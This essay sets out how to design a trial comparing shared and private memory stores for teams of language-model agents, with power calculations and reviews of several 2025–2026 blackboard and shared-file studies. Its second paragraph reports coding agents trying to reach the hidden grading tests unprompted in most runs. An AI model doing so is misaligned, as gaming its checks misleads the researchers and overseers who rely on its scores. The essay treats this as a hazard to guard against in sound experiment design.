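Half the tasks should be independent, such as summarising unrelated contracts. The other half should resemble the hospital investigation, where one worker's material changes the right answer for several others, who cannot learn this from their own material. A shared store should help only with the second kind. If it also beat the private store on the contracts, the researchers would have reason to suspect an accidental difference between the arms.

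Experimenters also have to keep the agents from getting the answers. The coding agents in *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) looked for the hidden tests that would grade them, though no prompt suggested it. After the researchers replaced the tests with decoys, teams still tried to access them in four-fifths of 244 runs. In an arm with a shared store, one worker could pass a stolen answer to everyone, making the store seem more effective than it was.

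Each task should have one token limit for the whole group, including the parent's work and everything the workers read. Counting only output would make a store look more efficient than it is, because most of the tokens it uses go to reading. In Destefanis and Aste's runs with eight agents, rereading earlier text took about 10.5 million tokens per run when agents could choose between messages and files.

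A reasonable objection to a fixed token limit is that cutting an arrangement short changes it. For this reason, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) let total token use vary when it compared five ways of organising forecasting agents with the same model, tools and questions. A three-stage pipeline used about 3.6 times as many tokens as three agents forecasting independently. But if token use can vary freely, an arrangement can win by using more tokens. A compromise is to run every arrangement under both a low and a high limit, report how many tokens each one used, and let those that used fewer put their leftover tokens towards second attempts.

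Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also follow Ao and colleagues in arguing that researchers can't credit a gain to coordination if the systems they compare had access to different information. Workers in different arms of this trial will see different things, because sharing helps by changing what each worker sees. So each arm should give its group as a whole the same material at the start.

### Measuring repetition, copied errors and review

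The researchers can measure duplicated work by building in an intermediate result that two workers need, like the repeated lemmas in HCH, and counting how often both work it out. They can measure copied errors by giving the laboratory worker a note with the wrong month for the new test, leaving the correct notice available, and counting the siblings whose answers rely on the wrong month. Any such answers in the private-store arm must be coincidences, so that arm supplies the baseline.

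In the review test, a reviewer receives the finished record and the original sources without knowing whether the record contains a planted mistake. Timing stops when the reviewer identifies the mistake, or after 30 minutes. Some records should contain no planted mistake, so that the researchers can count false alarms. The researchers should report the share of mistakes found within the limit as well as the average time, because a reviewer who never finds the mistake has no finishing time.

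Workers in some arms may correct planted mistakes themselves, so reviewers in those arms would see only the ones that were hard to spot. The fairest overall measure is therefore the share of planted mistakes that neither the workers nor the reviewer catches.

### How many tasks are enough

The number of tasks needed in each arm to tell success rates p₁ and p₂ apart is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

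The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false positive at 5 percent. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it is real (80 percent power). For success rates of 70 and 80 percent, the part in square brackets is 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37, and n is about 290.

| Success rates to tell apart | Tasks per arm |
|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | 59 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 |

Five arms with 290 tasks each require 1,450 runs, or 2,900 for both kinds of task. To compare the shared store with each of the other four arms and keep the chance of any false positive at 5 percent, the researchers need about 410 tasks per arm. Six workers on one task count as one observation because they share material and affect one another's answers.

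Using the same tasks in every arm can reduce the number of tasks needed. Suppose the shared store solves 15 percent of tasks that the private store fails, and fails 5 percent that the private store solves. The gap is still 10 points, but about 155 tasks are enough to detect it, because tasks with the same result in both arms no longer add noise.

Published comparisons are often smaller than this. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov used 100 questions and found no statistically significant difference between any two arrangements after correcting for the number of comparisons. With 100 separate tasks per arm, a trial would detect a real difference between success rates of 70 and 80 percent only about 38 percent of the time. Destefanis and Aste ran most of their configurations ten times, which gives a single success rate a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

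The review test can be smaller if the differences between arms are large. If reviewers find 50 percent of the mistakes in one arm and 80 percent in another, about 36 records per arm are enough to detect the difference. With five arms and a limit of half an hour per record, the reviewing takes at most 90 hours.

### Messages and shared files on the same tasks

Two studies from 2026 directly compare messages with shared files. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Silo-Bench*, divided the data for 30 algorithmic problems among teams of 2 to 100 agents. For some problems, such as finding the largest number, one agent only has to collect everybody's partial results. For others, such as sorting all the numbers, any agent's data can affect any part of the answer. The table shows the average share of agents that ended with the correct answer:

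| Model | Direct messages | Broadcast to everyone | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9% | 40.4% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 14.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that shared files do worse in most cases. Files scored below direct messages with all three models but above broadcasts with two. Each percentage comes from 180 runs, so even DeepSeek's gaps of 7 to 9 points could be due to chance. Teams with shared files also produced 5 to 63 percent fewer output tokens per round than teams with direct messages, and nobody knows how they would have scored with the same number of tokens.

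One common failure was submitting an answer before hearing from enough of the other agents, which happened in 37 percent of the runs that Liu and colleagues analysed. An instruction to look again before answering, like the one that made such a difference to GPT-6 Astra, would be easy to test here.

Liu and colleagues also gave a single agent all the data. On the hardest problems, at the size used for two agents, GPT-OSS-120B working alone was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent when two agents each held half the data. The five-arm trial should include a single worker with all the material whenever it fits in one context, because there is no reason to divide the job if that worker does better than the team.

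Destefanis and Aste studied teams of up to 16 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents could always send messages. One rule banned shared files apart from the finished program, another made them optional, and a third required agents to pass all shared information through files. When the specification was divided among eight agents, requiring files cut output tokens by 42 percent compared with making them optional. When agents wrote successive steps of a chain, requiring files raised output tokens by 10 percent, because the agents were already passing their work through files. With 16 agents on a longer chain, requiring files raised token use from 333,000 to 578,000 per run, and every run succeeded under both rules.

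In some runs of the first task, two agents received contradictory versions of a rule, which is close to planting an error. For teams of four and eight combined, 49 of 60 runs succeeded with files banned, 46 with files allowed and 47 with files required. There is no sign here that files make such a contradiction easier or harder to resolve, but the evidence is weak. The agents could reach the hidden tests in these runs. The tests also accepted only one version of the rule, so a team could settle the disagreement and still fail.

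Giving agents a way to communicate also doesn't make any of them responsible for a decision. When eight agents each wrote one step of a calculation, all ten runs failed because neighbouring agents disagreed about whether to round at every step or once at the end. They could use both messages and files, and they discussed rounding in every run.

Destefanis and Aste also ran one set of configurations in two batches with the same model. On the divided specification, the batches gave incompatible estimates of how fast messaging grows with team size. Researchers should therefore mix the five arms within each batch, instead of running the tree one week and the store the next.

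### A board that every chosen agent reads

In Han and Zhang's blackboard system, a language model called the control unit acts as the scheduler. For each question, another model first writes descriptions of suitable experts, and each description becomes an agent. These agents join a standing group that includes a planner, a critic, a cleaner that removes useless messages, and a decider. In each round, the control unit reads the board and chooses which agents act. Each chosen agent receives the entire board in its prompt and adds a message. The process stops when the decider gives an answer, or after four rounds.

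Han and Zhang tested the system on six sets of questions in general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, randomly assigning each agent either Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B. It averaged 81.7 percent, compared with 80.6 percent for the best rival team, Chateval. They report a gain of 4.3 points over single models that reason step by step, but the baseline for that figure is the average of Qwen and the weaker Llama. Qwen alone scored 80.1 percent, so the gain over it was 1.6 points.

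The comparison is cleaner when every agent uses the same model. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen agents sharing a board scored 78.6 percent, and Qwen alone scored 76.4. Llama agents sharing a board scored 58.4 percent, below Llama alone at 62.2. A board doesn't reliably improve a model's answers, at least on problems like these. Every agent also received the whole question, so the test left out the main reason to have a store, which is that some agents hold facts that others lack.

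The benefit of the scheduler is much clearer. When Han and Zhang removed it and let each agent decide whether to respond, token use on the mathematics problems rose from 4.7 million to 13.9 million, while accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points. They got similar results on the two other sets of questions.

The cleaner deletes messages, which makes the work harder to review. When it only marked them as redundant, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points, though this may be chance. A store could instead hide these messages from the agents but keep them for reviewers, which should preserve any benefit of removing them from the board.

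Han and Zhang didn't compare their shared board with separate memories for each agent, and they list this comparison as future work. A setup with separate memories would be close to the private-store arm.

### Volunteers who can't read each other's replies

*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a board to find data. It has to answer a question from a large collection of files without knowing which ones are relevant. The system first sorts the files into groups, and a helper agent studies each group. The main agent then posts a request describing the data it needs, and each helper decides whether it can help. In one example, three of eight helpers replied, and together they identified all the necessary files.

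The closest baseline had the same main agent and helpers, but the main agent had to call helpers by name. These are the average scores across three sets of data science questions:

| Model | Helpers called by name | Helpers volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27.6% | 31.4% |

The gain appears with all four models, and both arms use the same helpers and files, so this is better evidence than most. However, in a sample of 50 questions, the board cost 1.8 times as much per question. A posted request also reaches every helper but uses only one of the main agent's ten permitted actions, so the main agent could probably consult more helpers before running out of actions. A baseline that sends each request directly to every helper would show whether the board itself adds anything.

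Helpers' replies go to a separate board that only the main agent can read, because Salemi and colleagues wanted to stop helpers from influencing one another. In the terms used here, the system is a strict tree whose parent puts each question to all its children. That could have helped at the hospital, but only if the parent had thought to ask, "Does anyone know of a change that affected every ward in March?" The laboratory worker could then have mentioned the new test.

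### Searching for a program from a board

*ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a board to guide the search for programs that solve competition problems. One part of the board describes the problem, and others hold possible strategies, tests that earlier drafts failed, and possible repairs. The system chooses a draft, tests it, records any failure on the board, and uses the board's contents to produce new drafts. If one draft crashes on an empty list, the system can immediately test drafts that follow a different strategy on an empty list too.

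To choose a draft, the system calculates a priority for each branch of the search:

average score + C × √(ln(N + 1) / n)

Here n is the number of times the system has visited the branch, N is the number of visits to the point where the branch splits off, and C controls how strongly the system favours branches with few visits. Suppose C is 1 and N is 20. A branch with ten visits and an average score of 0.6 has a priority of 1.15. A branch with two visits and an average score of 0.4 has a priority of 1.63, so the system is more likely to try it next, despite its lower score.

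Across four models and four sets of problems, ARIADNE solved 29.7 percent of problems on the first attempt, compared with 17.7 percent for CodeSim, the strongest rival. Wei and colleagues say they kept the budgets consistent, but in their GPT-4o results ARIADNE used 1.9 to 2.5 times as many tokens as CodeSim. It used only 6 to 14 percent more tokens per solved problem, because it solved more problems. They do not report how CodeSim performs with ARIADNE's full budget, which it could spend on repeated attempts.

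They also replaced the search method and kept the board. On one set of problems, a greedy search that never backtracks solved 34.7 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for the full method and 18.0 percent for CodeSim. The search method therefore explains only a small part of the lead over CodeSim. The rest could come from the board, from the agents that write tests and repair code, or from the extra tokens. None of the experiments removed the board. It would be easy to build an equivalent of the private store by letting each branch see only its own failed tests.

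### Teams that share a directory

In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) have identical agents work on the same task in one file system. Each agent has its own scratch directory. The agents share a log that they can only add to, a list of scores, and records of the approaches they have adopted and the evidence against those approaches. They claim approaches by creating numbered directories. The instructions discourage the team from settling on one approach too early.

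An automatic verifier scores every approach, as in the TopCoder contest. Since every agent has the whole task, the right control is a team of the same size that uses the same verifier but whose agents can't read each other's logs. The control team's score is its best result.

*Agensh* (2026) describes much larger teams. The average share of tests passed rose from 19.3 percent with one agent to 28.8 percent with 128. The agents had a shared workspace, a messaging system, and a record of findings, failed approaches and claimed tasks. The larger teams presumably also used far more tokens. The result suggests that large teams can be useful, but it doesn't show which of these features made them so.

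### Which claims hold up

| Study | Tokens used with the board or files | Did it include a private store? |
|---|---|---|
| Han and Zhang | 13% fewer than Chateval on mathematics | No |
| Salemi and colleagues | Cost 1.8 times as much as calling helpers by name | No |
| Wei and colleagues | 1.9 to 2.5 times as many as CodeSim | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 5% to 63% fewer output tokens per round than direct messages | No |
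| Destefanis and Aste | 42% less output or 10% more with eight agents, depending on the task | No |
| Abrahamsson and colleagues | Same limit of 20 steps per agent in both stores | Yes |

The best-supported claim, and the narrowest, is that agents that each hold half of a calculation can complete it through a shared store but not without sharing. Han and Zhang also give good evidence that a scheduler saves tokens, because they removed only the scheduler. Destefanis and Aste again found that shared files save tokens on message-heavy work when they made the hidden tests inaccessible.

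The evidence that blackboards make teams of language models more accurate is much weaker. ARIADNE led its comparison, but it also added new agents and a new search method and used about twice the tokens. Salemi and colleagues changed less, but their result is about how a parent asks for help, so it isn't evidence that siblings benefit from reading one another's work. In the one study that compared the accuracy of messages and files on the same tasks across several models, files did slightly worse than direct messages.

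None of the six studies in the table timed a reviewer looking for a planted mistake. Abrahamsson and colleagues have released complete logs of their agents' steps, so someone could plant mistakes in copies of those logs and time reviewers now. With at most 20 steps per agent, the logs are too short to show how review works on a large store, but they would be enough to find faults in the test itself.
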